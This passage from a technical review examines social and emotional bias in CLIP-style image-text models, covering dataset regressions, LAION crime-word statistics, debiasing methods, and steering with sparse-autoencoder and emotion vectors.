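| Young / old | 0.01 ± 0.74 | 1.42 |

The average of about zero for age combines two opposite results. In pictures, older people were closer to the pleasant items, but in text, younger people's names were closer. The result for race also depends on which combination of images and text is compared. When the researchers compared photographs of people with words, which is the combination closest to zero-shot classification, African Americans were on average slightly closer to the pleasant words.

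Overall, 79% of the 3,406 results had the same direction as in humans. But eight of the 26 tests are about things such as flowers and weapons, not people. If nearly all the results on those eight matched the human direction, the share for the tests about people would be only about 69%.

The choice of unpleasant pictures may also have affected the race tests, since two of the 25 show Ku Klux Klan rallies. Names or photographs of Black people could be close to those two pictures because captions about racism mention both Black people and the Klan.

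### Dataset, filtering, architecture and size

To find out what predicts these effect sizes, Ghate and colleagues fitted the regression

$$d=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_2\,\text{architecture}+\beta_3\,\text{dataset}+\beta_4\log(\text{dataset size})+\dots$$

where the dots stand for terms that let each kind of test have its own average and its own response to size. The dataset coefficients are differences from CC12M, a collection of 12 million pairs whose makers removed offensive content and replaced people's names with a placeholder.

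| Training data | How its makers chose the pairs | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | a neural network picked them from a web crawl | 0.61 (0.38–0.84) |
| CommonPool | web crawl, several versions | 0.40 (0.19–0.61) |
| DataComp | filtered from CommonPool | 0.36 (0.15–0.57) |
| OpenAI's collection | text contains a phrase from a fixed list | 0.35 (0.16–0.54) |
| LAION | OpenAI's CLIP gave them a high similarity | 0.33 (0.13–0.54) |
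| YFCC15M | Flickr photographs with usable titles or descriptions | 0.23 (0.03–0.44) |

Neither dataset size nor any type of architecture had a significant effect at the researchers' threshold of p < 0.01. The coefficient for dataset size was small but positive (0.06, p = 0.037), and the coefficient for the number of parameters was close to zero (0.01).

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data for quality tends to increase bias, because DFN has the highest coefficient. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that datasets differ. DataComp is a filtered version of CommonPool, yet its coefficient is slightly lower. CC12M and YFCC15M have the lowest coefficients, but they are also by far the smallest datasets, and a linear adjustment for size may not fully correct for that.

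A larger problem is that the regression pools all the tests. A model gets a higher d both for separating flowers from insects more sharply and for placing Black people nearer to unpleasant items. DFN's coefficient could therefore partly reflect a closer match to what people find pleasant.

The relation between effect sizes and accuracy supports this reading. On 35 classification and retrieval tasks, more accurate models had larger effect sizes for flowers and insects (correlations of .44 to .69) and for instruments and weapons (.71 to .82). For race, the only significant correlation was .35, in the tests that used pictures alone. For gender, two correlations were negative (−.51 and −.27), so men were closer to the pleasant items in more accurate models than in less accurate ones. The researchers see this as a possible new stereotype, but it could equally be a smaller gap, since the average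 association favours women. These correlations don't fully support their warning that optimising for performance amplifies social bias.

### Who appears with words about crime

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) studies the influence of training data more directly, by looking at which people the captions describe in the roughly 376 million image-text pairs that were still available to download.

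A detection program first drew a box around every person it found. In a check of 200 images, a human annotator found no errors in 82.5%, a box around something that wasn't a person in 10%, and a missing box in 7.5%. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender is hard to recognise in them, which left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

They then used three multimodal chat models to label samples of the boxes for perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity. They trained two classifiers on the boxes where the models agreed and used them to label the whole collection. For the rare boxes with people of different genders, agreement between two of the three models was enough. About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people made up 28%, about four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the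 boxes gave no clear indication of race.

For the analysis of crime, the researchers collected images whose captions contained any of 63 words, such as "terrorist", "thief", "arrest" and "fraud". They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the collection:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{share among images with crime words}}{\text{share in the whole collection}}-1$$

| Group | Δ |
|---|---|
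| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people appeared with crime words about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict. They also had the highest share of negative captions of any racial group, at 40% when captions were scored automatically for sentiment and neutral ones were left out. The share was 33% for men and 21% for women.

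This fits the strong association between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist" that Hamidieh's team found in a model trained on LAION-2B, a larger collection from the same project. But a caption describes the whole picture, so the person in it could be a victim, a judge or a police officer. The word list also includes "acquittal", "prosecution" and "battery", so some captions may be about lawyers or phones.

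### How much of the models' bias co-occurrence explains

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether such counts predict what a model learns, using gender and 2,261 social categories such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each category, they looked at pictures whose captions mention it and that show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women. In CLIP models trained on the same collection, they measured how much closer the category's text vector was to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

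The two measures correlated at .75 to .84, depending on the set of test pictures. A straight line explained between 57% and 71% of the variance and fit best for test pictures from LAION-400M. More flexible curves explained only one to three percentage points more.

These percentages measure how well the data predicts which words lean towards women or men. They don't measure whether CLIP exaggerates the imbalance, because if a model doubled every imbalance in its data, the line would still fit perfectly. The researchers also didn't retrain a model with the captions changed, so the link is a strong correlation that hasn't been shown to be causal.

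The result also covers only gender. The researchers call their findings on race inconclusive, because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who aren't White. So for the association between Middle Eastern people and terrorism, there is evidence of an imbalance in the captions and of an association in the models, but no measurement of how much the captions contribute to the models' association. Part of the association may come from an older model, because LAION's makers kept only image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as similar, which could have favoured pairs that match CLIP's stereotypes.

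### When a machine labels perceived race

Two people who labelled 648 of the images for race agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The classifier's labels matched theirs almost as closely (0.638). So the classifier reproduces human impressions about as well as another person would, but those impressions are uncertain. Disagreement was high among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern categories, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian. The categories are also inconsistent, since some refer to skin colour and others to a region.

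Errors of this kind can bias the crime figures in either direction. If the classifier mislabels White people as Middle Eastern at random, the Middle Eastern group includes many White people, whose rate is lower, and the true difference is larger than +206%. But if the classifier is more likely to choose "Middle Eastern" for pictures with soldiers or weapons, it creates part of the association. This is plausible because the researchers found its training pictures by searching captions for countries and related terms, and the results would include news photographs from wars. They also noticed that the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. Having people label a sample of the crime pictures with the background covered would help distinguish the two kinds of error.

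Publishing such labels also carries risks. Girrbach and colleagues stress that the labels record perceived appearance, not identity, and that later work could treat them as fact or use them for surveillance. They release the gender and race labels only on request.

### Do larger datasets make it worse?

Several studies have compared models of the same architecture trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) repeated a test from the original CLIP paper in which the possible labels for a face include insulting ones. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 14 models in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *New research scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024), the models trained on LAION-2B were more likely to label Black and Latino people as criminals.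 Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) also found more gender and racial bias with LAION-2B in *Data Matters Most*.

However, an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models, which Ghate and colleagues cite, linked larger datasets with less gender bias. In their inversion study, Kazemi's team also got fewer sexual pictures for actresses' names from models trained on LAION-2B than from those trained on the smaller LAION-400M.

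In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. They scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst. Models trained on more data tended to do better on this task (a rank correlation of .57) and on a harder test with cars in misleading surroundings (.41). Model size had almost no correlation with performance on the cars (.05). When two models differed only in size, the larger one did worse on the cars by an average of 4 percentage points.

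Much of the conflict probably arises because the studies measure different things. Recognising that a man is blond requires accurate perception, which more and better data improves, but placing Black faces near "criminal" is an association that more data can strengthen if the extra captions repeat it. A model could easily have both accurate perception and strong associations of this kind. DFN's largest version had the best worst-group accuracy on hair colour (86.2%) in the study by Sarridis and colleagues, and DFN had the highest coefficient for associations in the 131-model regression.

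The comparisons of LAION-400M and LAION-2B also involve only two sizes, so they can't show a general law. Which pictures a dataset contains seems to matter more than how many it has. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman (2024) came closest to isolating the effect of the data by training CLIP-style models on the full LAION-400M and on a version with near-duplicates removed. Removing them strengthened some biases and weakened others. A modified pruning procedure that took fairness into account did better in nearly all cases.

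### Why correcting one encoder is not enough

Retraining a model on better data is expensive, so many researchers try to correct the vectors afterwards. A method called Biased Prompts, which the survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) describes, calculates a group direction from text prompts and removes it from the text vectors. In its simplest form, with a direction g of length 1 for gender, the method subtracts (T·g)g from each text vector T, so the score with an image I becomes

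$$I\cdot T-(I\cdot g)(T\cdot g)$$

If we ignore the rescaling to length 1, also subtracting g from the image would not change this score. So correcting the text would be enough if both encoders represented gender along the same direction.

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, present evidence that CLIP's image and text encoders have different biases. Their association tests found a significant link between men and careers in the image vectors. In the text vectors, the significant associations concerned race and gender in science. The science association had opposite signs in the two encoders, though it wasn't significant for images.

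Suppose the gender direction is $g_T$ in the text vectors and $g_I$ in the image vectors. If two otherwise identical pictures of a man and a woman differ by a step δ along $g_I$, the text correction leaves a difference in their scores of

$$\delta\,\big[\,T\cdot g_I-(T\cdot g_T)(g_T\cdot g_I)\,\big]$$

With invented values of 0.10 for $T\cdot g_I$, 0.05 for $T\cdot g_T$ and 0.4 for the overlap between the two directions, the bracket falls only from 0.10 to 0.08. Most of the gender difference remains, and the text has lost some information that may have been needed to match it to pictures correctly. Zhang and colleagues call this loss of matching ability over-debiasing.

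### Correcting both encoders together

Their own method keeps CLIP frozen and trains a small extra module B on photographs of faces with texts that name a group. For any vector, the module estimates the part that represents the group, and the method subtracts it:

$$\bar T=T-B(T),\qquad \bar I=I-B(I)$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses, $\alpha L_{cd}+(1-\alpha)L_{ba}$. The alignment loss $L_{ba}$ trains the module to remove similar content from a picture and its text. It compares B(T) with a long list of recent texts and B(I) with the corresponding pictures, converts each set of similarities into probabilities, and penalises the difference between the two distributions.

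The counterfactual loss $L_{cd}$ swaps the group word in half of the texts, for example "male" for "female". It then trains the corrected text to have the same pattern of similarities to pictures as the text had before the swap. The module can't do this for both versions while keeping them apart, so it learns to drop the difference between them. The rest of the pattern stays, which preserves CLIP's ability to match pictures with texts. A similar term does this for images, without swapping.

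The main measure, MaxSkew, is the logarithm of the ratio between the most over-represented group's share of the top search results and its fair share. A value of 0.218 means that group has roughly 24% more than its fair share. The table shows the gender results for ViT-B/16, with the joint method trained on FairFace. CLIP-clip, an earlier method, finds the coordinates that reveal the most about gender in the images and deletes them from both the image and text vectors.

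| Method | Skew, FairFace | Skew, UTKFace | Skew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 | 68.3% |
| Biased Prompts (text only) | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 65.1% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.478 | 68.0% |
| Joint method | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 68.1% |

The joint method reduced skew the most and lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points. Correcting the text alone lowered it by more than 3 points and made the results on UTKFace less balanced than before. With the joint method, CLIP found the right picture for a caption among its top five results 84.3% of the time, down from 85.5%.

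On FACET, which shows whole people instead of cropped faces, the favoured gender was still over-represented by about 56%, compared with 61% originally. Age skew was even harder to reduce, falling only from 0.657 to 0.608 on FairFace. Race skew fell more, from 0.528 to 0.353. Without the alignment loss it fell only to 0.492, so aligning the two encoders evidently matters for race. It mattered much less for gender, where skew was 0.095 without the loss and 0.080 with it.

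Correcting only the text can also work. With the larger ViT-L/14, Biased Prompts reduced age skew on all three picture sets more than the joint method trained on FairFace did, though it also lowered accuracy more. Al Sahili and colleagues also found that the best method depends on the model and its data. Biased Prompts worked best for gender in OpenAI's smaller models, while two other methods reduced racial skew more reliably in OpenCLIP. None of the methods they tested eliminated the bias.

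### Does the valence go with the group?

Zhang and colleagues used pleasant and unpleasant items to test only the original CLIP. For the corrected vectors, they report how balanced the search results are, which doesn't show whether one group is still closer to unpleasant words.

The geometry suggests that it could be. Let Δ be the difference between the average image vectors of two groups, and u a valence direction of length 1. The gap in valence between the groups is then Δ·u. Removing a group direction g from every image changes it to

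$$\Delta\cdot u-(\Delta\cdot g)(g\cdot u)$$

If g points exactly along Δ, removing it eliminates the gap for every valence direction. But a direction based on prompts such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" won't exactly match the average difference between real photographs. If the gap is 0.03, Δ·g is 0.2 and g·u is 0.1, removing g subtracts 0.02 and leaves a third of the gap. Photographs of the two groups may still differ in expression, clothing or setting, and CLIP can associate each of these with good or bad things. The gap could even grow if g had been offsetting some of these differences.

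Even a perfect match would equalise only the averages. Hausladen's team found that smiling changed the scores of Black women more than those of other groups. Subtracting the same direction from every face might not remove this difference, because a frown could still change some groups' scores more than others', even if their average valence were equal. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) argues against treating bias as a single coordinate. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find and adjust "social neurons" for attributes such as gender, age and race. Measuring valence before and after such an adjustment would show whether it changes along with the group features.

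One could also remove the valence direction u from pictures of people and leave the group information alone. That would close the gap along u by construction, and a search for "a photo of a woman" could still work normally. But CLIP would lose much of the information that distinguishes a smile from a scowl, which may be what someone searching for "a friendly face" needs.

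## Does changing the feature change what the model says?

Editing features inside image-text models can change their output, and in multimodal chat models this works for emotion. There is much less evidence that these models use the valence features in CLIP's image encoder. The main steering experiments on CLIP dealt with objects, hair colour and writing, while the main experiment on emotion edited the chat model's layers after the encoder.

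### Why a probe needs an intervention

A probe can predict ratings very well from a coordinate that the rest of the model ignores. Suppose two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, always rise and fall together in photographs, but the next layer's result depends only on x₂. A probe that uses only x₁ predicts pleasantness as well as one that uses x₂, but changing x₁ doesn't change the model's output. Testing on new photographs doesn't reveal this, because the two coordinates move together there too.

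An intervention can distinguish x₁ from x₂, because amplifying x₂ changes the output and amplifying x₁ doesn't. Suppressing a feature comes closer than amplifying it to testing whether the model relies on it, because suppression removes only the amount that a real picture produces.

Both kinds of edit need a control, because any large enough push can disrupt a network. The usual control is to push by the same amount in a random direction. If that changes the answers just as much, the edit has merely damaged the model. This control is fairly easy to pass, because a random direction rarely overlaps much with anything the model uses. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, its cosine with any given feature is typically only about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016. A stricter control is to edit a different meaningful property, or to check that the emotion edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

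### Steering features inside CLIP

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* scores thousands of features by how much they can change CLIP's output. The researchers used ViT-B/32, whose layers hold 768 numbers for each patch of the picture, and trained sparse autoencoders with 49,152 features. They set one feature to a fixed value in every patch and compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after. If $P_i(w)$ is the probability of word w for picture i before the edit and $\tilde P_i(w)$ the probability after it, the steerability of feature f is

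$$S_f=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{w}\big(\tilde P_i(w)-P_i(w)\big)^2$$

If CLIP starts with its probability spread thinly over many words and the edit moves all of it to one word, the score is about 1. If the edit instead spreads the probability equally over ten words, the score is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, which is the researchers' cut-off for calling a feature steerable.

In the deeper layers, 10–15% of features and a similar share of raw neurons passed. Of 12,000 features sampled from the last layer, 1,322 passed, and about 100 of these could move nearly all the probability to a single word. One of the strongest was a feature for dragons.

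The researchers also compared a quarter of the features in that layer with a quarter of its neurons. The features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and the neurons to about 50. The features reached more words because there were far more of them, over 12,000 compared with 192 neurons. On average, each neuron reached more words than each feature did.

The score ignores meaning, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally gets the same score as one that promotes two synonyms. The researchers also raised each feature to 150, where the output had stopped changing, and they acknowledge that such values may be far outside the normal range. The 10–15% therefore measures what the features can do when forced to such values, and gives little information about what they do with real pictures.

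### Suppressing a misleading cue

The same study includes suppression tests, which are more informative about real pictures. In one, CLIP classified people in celebrity photographs as men or women, a task in which hair colour can cause errors. The researchers selected the features that were more active on average for blond people than for others, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on the group that CLIP classified worst.

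That accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% with the best layer and autoencoder. It reached 86.7% when the researchers accepted losses of up to 4 points in other groups. Zeroing random features instead made almost no difference. Removing the hair features changed the answers to a question about gender, so CLIP evidently relied on them to some extent. The 3.3-point gain is small, however. All the accuracies for this group are multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group contained 180 photographs and that the gain came from six of them.

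In a second test, CLIP classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds on misleading backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% under the looser rule.

The third test concerned misleading written words, which can change CLIP's answer on a large share of pictures. To find the responsible features, the researchers compared ordinary ImageNet pictures with copies that had a word added. They suppressed 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, which lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. The table shows accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading writing. The earlier defence is the learned token placed before the category name in the prompt.

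| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Learned prompt token | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppression alone beat the earlier defence on only one of the three sets, by one point. Combining the two methods did at least as well as either one alone on all three sets.

The features that the paper names concern things like dragons, trees, helicopters, sand, blond hair and writing, and none concerns emotion. The selection rule would work for emotion too, with angry and calm faces in place of blond and dark-haired ones.

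### Features that have a clear label but don't steer

A clearly labelled anger feature may not steer what the model says. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured how well labels fitted and how well steering worked for all 65,536 features of an autoencoder on a larger CLIP encoder. An automatic tool labelled each feature and scored the label's fit. To measure steering, they gave the chat model LLaVA a blank white picture, overwrote one feature in the encoder's output for every patch, and asked for one word describing the picture. They then compared LLaVA's answer with the feature's label.

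| | Steers less than average | Steers more than average |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits worse than average | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Label fits better than average | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise that only about 19% of the features both had a well-fitting label and steered better than average. If the two properties were independent, about 17% would do so. The table shows that 49% of the features with a well-fitting label steered better than average, compared with 41% of the others. The two properties are therefore only loosely related, and convincing top pictures are weak evidence of an emotion feature's effect on the output.

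The dictionary may not contain a feature for a given emotion. The autoencoder had a feature for 96% of 1,197 visual concepts, but for only 28% of 20,000 common English words. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore remove the least useful features and add new ones for concepts that the user lists. They report that this raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on average. A user could add emotion features the same way, by listing emotion words.

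A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly, so every edit made through one introduces some error. Qin and colleagues found that using the rebuilt activations lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by about 1 to 2 points. Their Sparse CLIP avoids this problem because its sparse features are the encoder's output. On average, it was as accurate as a dense version across six standard classification tests (75.6% vs. 75.1%), but it was slightly worse at finding the right picture for a caption (43.7% vs. 45.5%).

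Qin and colleagues then connected Sparse CLIP to a language model and report, as a proof of concept, that editing the vision features changes how the language model describes a picture. Testing valence requires the same setup, in which researchers edit features in the image encoder and look for changes in the language model's description. The result for Sparse CLIP wouldn't settle the question for ordinary CLIP, whose features may be organised differently.

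### Emotion vectors in three chat models

The most detailed experiments on emotion come from Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*. They studied three chat models with about 8 billion parameters each: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. For each model, they derived directions for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from seven sources.

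| Source | Material | Examples per emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | generated stories | 1,200 |
| Qwen3-Max | generated stories | 1,200 |
| Qwen3-VL | generated stories | 1,200 |
| AffectNet | photographs of faces | 3,000 |
| RAF-DB | photographs of faces | 281–500 |
| Qwen-Image | generated portraits | 3,000 |
| Qwen-Image | generated scenes | 3,000 |

Each story follows a character who feels the emotion, but hardly any of the stories the researchers generated contain the emotion word. Each source also has neutral examples.

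The researchers ran the examples through a model and recorded the activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers. For pictures they averaged over all the image positions, and for stories over everything from the 50th token on. Let $\mu_e$ be the average activation for emotion e. The emotion vector is

$$d_e=\mu_e-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j}\mu_j,\qquad r_e=d_e-\sum_k (d_e\cdot u_k)\,u_k,\qquad v_e=\frac{r_e}{\lVert r_e\rVert}$$

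Subtracting the average of the six emotions removes what they share, such as the presence of a face in every picture in a set. The $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the main directions in which the neutral examples vary, with enough of them included to cover half of that variation. Removing these directions should take out differences in things like pose or lighting. The last step rescales the vector to length 1.

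For the same emotion in the same model, the cosine similarities between vectors from stories and vectors from pictures were 0.15 to 0.31. These are low, but about ten to twenty times the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

### Stories can change how a model reads a face

To steer a model, Xing and colleagues added an emotion vector to the activation $h_t$ at every image position t:

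$$h_t\leftarrow h_t+s\,\bar\rho\,v_e$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average length of the activations in that layer, and s is the strength, usually 0.5. The researchers asked the model how the person in the picture feels, started its answer with "They feel", and measured the log-probability of each emotion word. They used pictures that the model had classified correctly in an earlier run and that they had not used to derive the vectors. The table shows the average change in log-probability for the injected emotion on AffectNet faces, using text vectors derived from Qwen3-VL's stories.

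| Model | Vector from pictures | Vector from stories | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | +4.96 | +4.77 | +0.19 |
| InternVL3.5 | +2.19 | +1.88 | +0.11 |
| Ministral-3 | +1.29 | +1.20 | +0.02 |

A rise of 4.96 makes the word about 140 times as probable, and a rise of 1.29 makes it 3.6 times as probable. The other emotion words became less probable on average. A negative s reversed both effects.

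Story vectors change Qwen3-VL's answers more than their similarity to picture vectors would predict. The average cosine between the two is 0.25, so if story vectors worked only through the part they share with picture vectors, they would act like picture vectors at a quarter of the strength. A picture vector at a fifth of the usual strength raised the log-probability by 1.66, so a quarter should raise it by about 2. The story vectors raised it by 4.77, so the rest of the story vector must also affect the answer. Qwen3-VL apparently has several directions that can each lead it to answer "angry". Two valence axes can therefore have the same effect on a later computation even if they differ a lot, as the picture and sentence axes in CLIP may.

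Xing and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL explain its answers. Without steering, it described one person as uncomfortable, irritated or possibly sick. With the happiness vector, it called the same person happy and cited a gentle smile and bright, crinkled eyes. The model supplied visual details to match the injected emotion, so its explanations are poor evidence of what its answers were based on.

### How specific is the effect?

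If the vectors just confused the model, they should also change its answers to other questions. The table shows how often steering Qwen3-VL changed its answers about emotion and about gender on RAF-DB faces. The last two columns show the change in the log odds of "safe" over "dangerous" when the researchers asked for that judgement instead. Negative values are shifts towards "dangerous".

| Injected emotion | Emotion answer changed | Gender answer changed | Safe or dangerous, RAF-DB | Safe or dangerous, AffectNet |
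|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 79% | 2% | −2.60 | −1.42 |
| Fear | 54% | 0% | −1.98 | −1.13 |
| Sadness | 62% | 0% | +0.52 | −0.30 |
| Surprise | 38% | 1% | +0.83 | +0.51 |
| Happiness | 38% | 4% | +0.77 | +0.59 |
| Disgust | 13% | 3% | +0.18 | −0.31 |

On average, steering changed 47% of the emotion answers and 2% of the gender answers. Part of this difference may be because the gender questions are more clear-cut. If the correct gender word usually leads by a wide margin, steering that easily changes an emotion answer won't change the gender answer. Steering with a gender vector of the same strength would show how easily the gender answers can change.

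A vector can also change the answer to something other than the intended emotion. In a larger test on 3,500 AffectNet pictures, the disgust vector produced the answer "disgusted" for only 32, less than 1%. The other vectors each produced their intended emotion for 14% to 60% of the pictures. A vector can make a word many times more probable without making it the most probable one.

The shift towards "dangerous" is the most relevant result here because no emotion word appears in the answer. Adding the anger vector cut the odds of "safe" to about a thirteenth on RAF-DB and a quarter on AffectNet. Subtracting the anger or fear vector moved the judgement towards "safe". Frightened people aren't usually dangerous, so fear and danger may be linked as parts of one topic, much as in CLIP's topic-like neurons. Disgust and sadness are also unpleasant, but their effects were small and changed sign between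 the two collections, so the model wasn't simply treating everything negative as dangerous.

Steering might change how the model reads a face, or it might just make an emotion word more likely. To test this, Xing and colleagues also asked the model about the feelings of someone other than the person pictured. On AffectNet, the vectors raised the matching word by 2.37 when the question was about the person in the picture, by 1.61 when it was about the assistant itself, and by 1.63 when it was about someone who wasn't in the picture. About two-thirds of the effect therefore appears even when the question isn't about the face. The remaining third is better evidence that steering changes how the model reads the picture.

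### Removing emotion from the activations

Adding a vector shows that the model can respond to it. To find out whether the model normally depends on these directions, the researchers removed them. If the columns of B are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the emotion vectors, the edit is

$$h\leftarrow h-h\,\mathbf B\mathbf B^{\top}$$

Centring makes the six vectors add up to zero, so they span only five dimensions. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL still chose the correct label out of seven (the six emotions and neutral).

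| Removed | RAF-DB | AffectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| One emotion vector | 94.6% | 90.2% |
| All five dimensions | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| Five random dimensions | 98.8% | 99.0% |

This is good evidence that the model relies on the five dimensions, because the activations come from real photographs and the researchers only remove information from them. But accuracy is still around 80% without these dimensions, far above the 14% expected from guessing, so the model must also get the emotion from elsewhere. That fits the steering results, in which quite different vectors led to the same answer. The edit also affects only one layer, and only the image positions.

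The random control is weak because five random dimensions out of 4,096 hold only about 0.1% of the squared length of a typical vector, and the emotion dimensions may well hold more. A better control would remove five dimensions that carry as much variation as the emotion dimensions but separate, for example, young from old faces. That would show more clearly whether the loss is specific to emotion.

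### The examples matter more than the model

The emotion vectors depend strongly on the source material used to derive them. To compare two sets of six vectors, Xing and colleagues ranked the distances between all 15 pairs of emotions in each set and correlated the rankings. The median correlation was .95 when the sets came from the same source in different models and .66 when they came from different sources in the same model. Linear CKA, a second measure of similarity, gave medians of .99 and .90.

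RAF-DB caused much of the difference. Its disgust vector is close to its happiness vector, and its fear vector is close to its anger vector. In the other sources, disgust tends to be close to anger, and fear to surprise. Of the 50 pictures that best matched the RAF-DB disgust vector, only 6% to 16% were labeled "disgust", while 32% to 46% were labeled "happiness". So two vectors with the same name may not represent the same thing.

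The high agreement between models is a little less impressive than it looks because all three processed the same pictures and stories, so any quirk of the sample would appear in all of them. InternVL3.5's language model is also based on Qwen3, so it isn't fully independent of Qwen3-VL. It would be fairer to compare vectors derived from separate halves of each source in different models.

Valence was still fairly stable. The researchers found the line along which the six vectors differ most and compared each emotion's position on it with human valence ratings. The median correlation across the 21 combinations of model and source was .90, and the lowest was .47. For arousal, measured along the second such line, the median was .58. Each correlation is based on only six points.

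Emotion vectors from one model can also work in another if they are rotated first. Ministral-3's and Qwen3-VL's vectors for the same emotion have a cosine of about zero, because the two models use different coordinates, and injecting one model's vectors into the other did almost nothing. Xing and colleagues then ran 3,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures through both models and calculated the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations. After this rotation, the Ministral-3 vectors raised the matching emotion word in Qwen3-VL by 3.33, compared with 4.96 for Qwen3-VL's own vectors. The rotation was fitted without any emotion labels, so the two models must arrange emotions similarly relative to other visual content.

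Xing and colleagues averaged the aligned vectors over all models and sources. The averaged vectors also steered two sizes of Gemma 3, which wasn't included in the average.

### The missing test of the encoder

In a chat model, the image encoder turns a picture into one vector per patch, an adapter converts these vectors, and the language model's layers process them together with the question. The emotion vectors lie about two-thirds of the way through the language model's layers. In Qwen3-VL, steering worked best between a quarter and half of the way through these layers, which is still after the encoder.

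These layers could produce an emotion vector without using any valence feature from the encoder. The encoder might supply only the shape of the mouth and the position of the eyebrows, and the language model might infer anger from those. Alternatively, the encoder might supply an anger feature that the language model uses directly. Both would give the same results in all the experiments by Xing and colleagues. Goh's team steered emotion neurons in CLIP's encoder itself, but only on a blank image.

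A direct test would swap the valence of two pictures at the encoder's output. Take a smiling and a frowning version of the same artificial face, such as those made by Hausladen's team, with encoder vectors $x_s$ and $x_f$. Fit a valence direction u, of length 1, to human ratings of other pictures. Then give the frowning face the smiling face's value along u and leave everything else alone:

$$x_f'=x_f+\big((x_s-x_f)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

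For a chat model, one would do this in every patch. If y is the log odds of "safe" over "dangerous" in the model's answer, the share of the difference that passes through u is

$$R=\frac{y(x_f')-y(x_f)}{y(x_s)-y(x_f)}$$

Suppose the smiling face scores 2.0 higher than the frowning one, and the swap raises the frowning face's score by 0.5. R is then 0.25, so a quarter of the model's response to the smile depends on the valence direction. Because the value along u comes from a real picture, the edit avoids the extreme activations of most steering experiments. As a control, one would repeat the swap along other directions along which the two pictures differ as much, and also ask about gender.

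If R is near zero even though u predicts ratings well, the model may be using other directions that carry the same information. One could then remove u, fit a new probe to what remains, and swap both directions together, repeating the process with each new direction until no probe can predict the ratings. If R is still near zero, the response to the smile must depend on something other than the valence that probes can detect.

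A high R for faces alone could mean that u only detects smiles, so u should also work for other pairs, such as a rusty gate and a freshly painted one, or a healthy dog and an injured one. If a direction fitted only to ratings of rooms also changed the model's answers about faces and dogs, it would be unlikely to represent only room features such as daylight and plants.

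## Do search, filtering and moderation systems act on these features?

Systems that rank or filter pictures by comparing CLIP vectors directly act, almost by definition, on the good and bad associations in those vectors. When developers train further layers on top of the encoder, the result depends much more on those layers and their training data. For example, two filters for unsafe images use the same CLIP encoder, but one flagged harmless pictures of women 28 times as often as harmless pictures of men, while the other did so 1.3 times as often.

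### Where the encoders are in use

An image-search tool can compare the vector of a typed phrase with the vectors of stored pictures and show the closest ones. Developers who assemble training data use the same kind of comparison to discard pictures that don't match their captions, and they run small classifiers on CLIP vectors to discard unsafe pictures. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, a documentation page for its data-preparation toolkit NeMo Curator, describes one such classifier. The classifier takes vectors from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and returns the probability that a picture is "not safe for work" (NSFW). According to NVIDIA, such filters are meant to keep generative models from learning to produce unsafe material.

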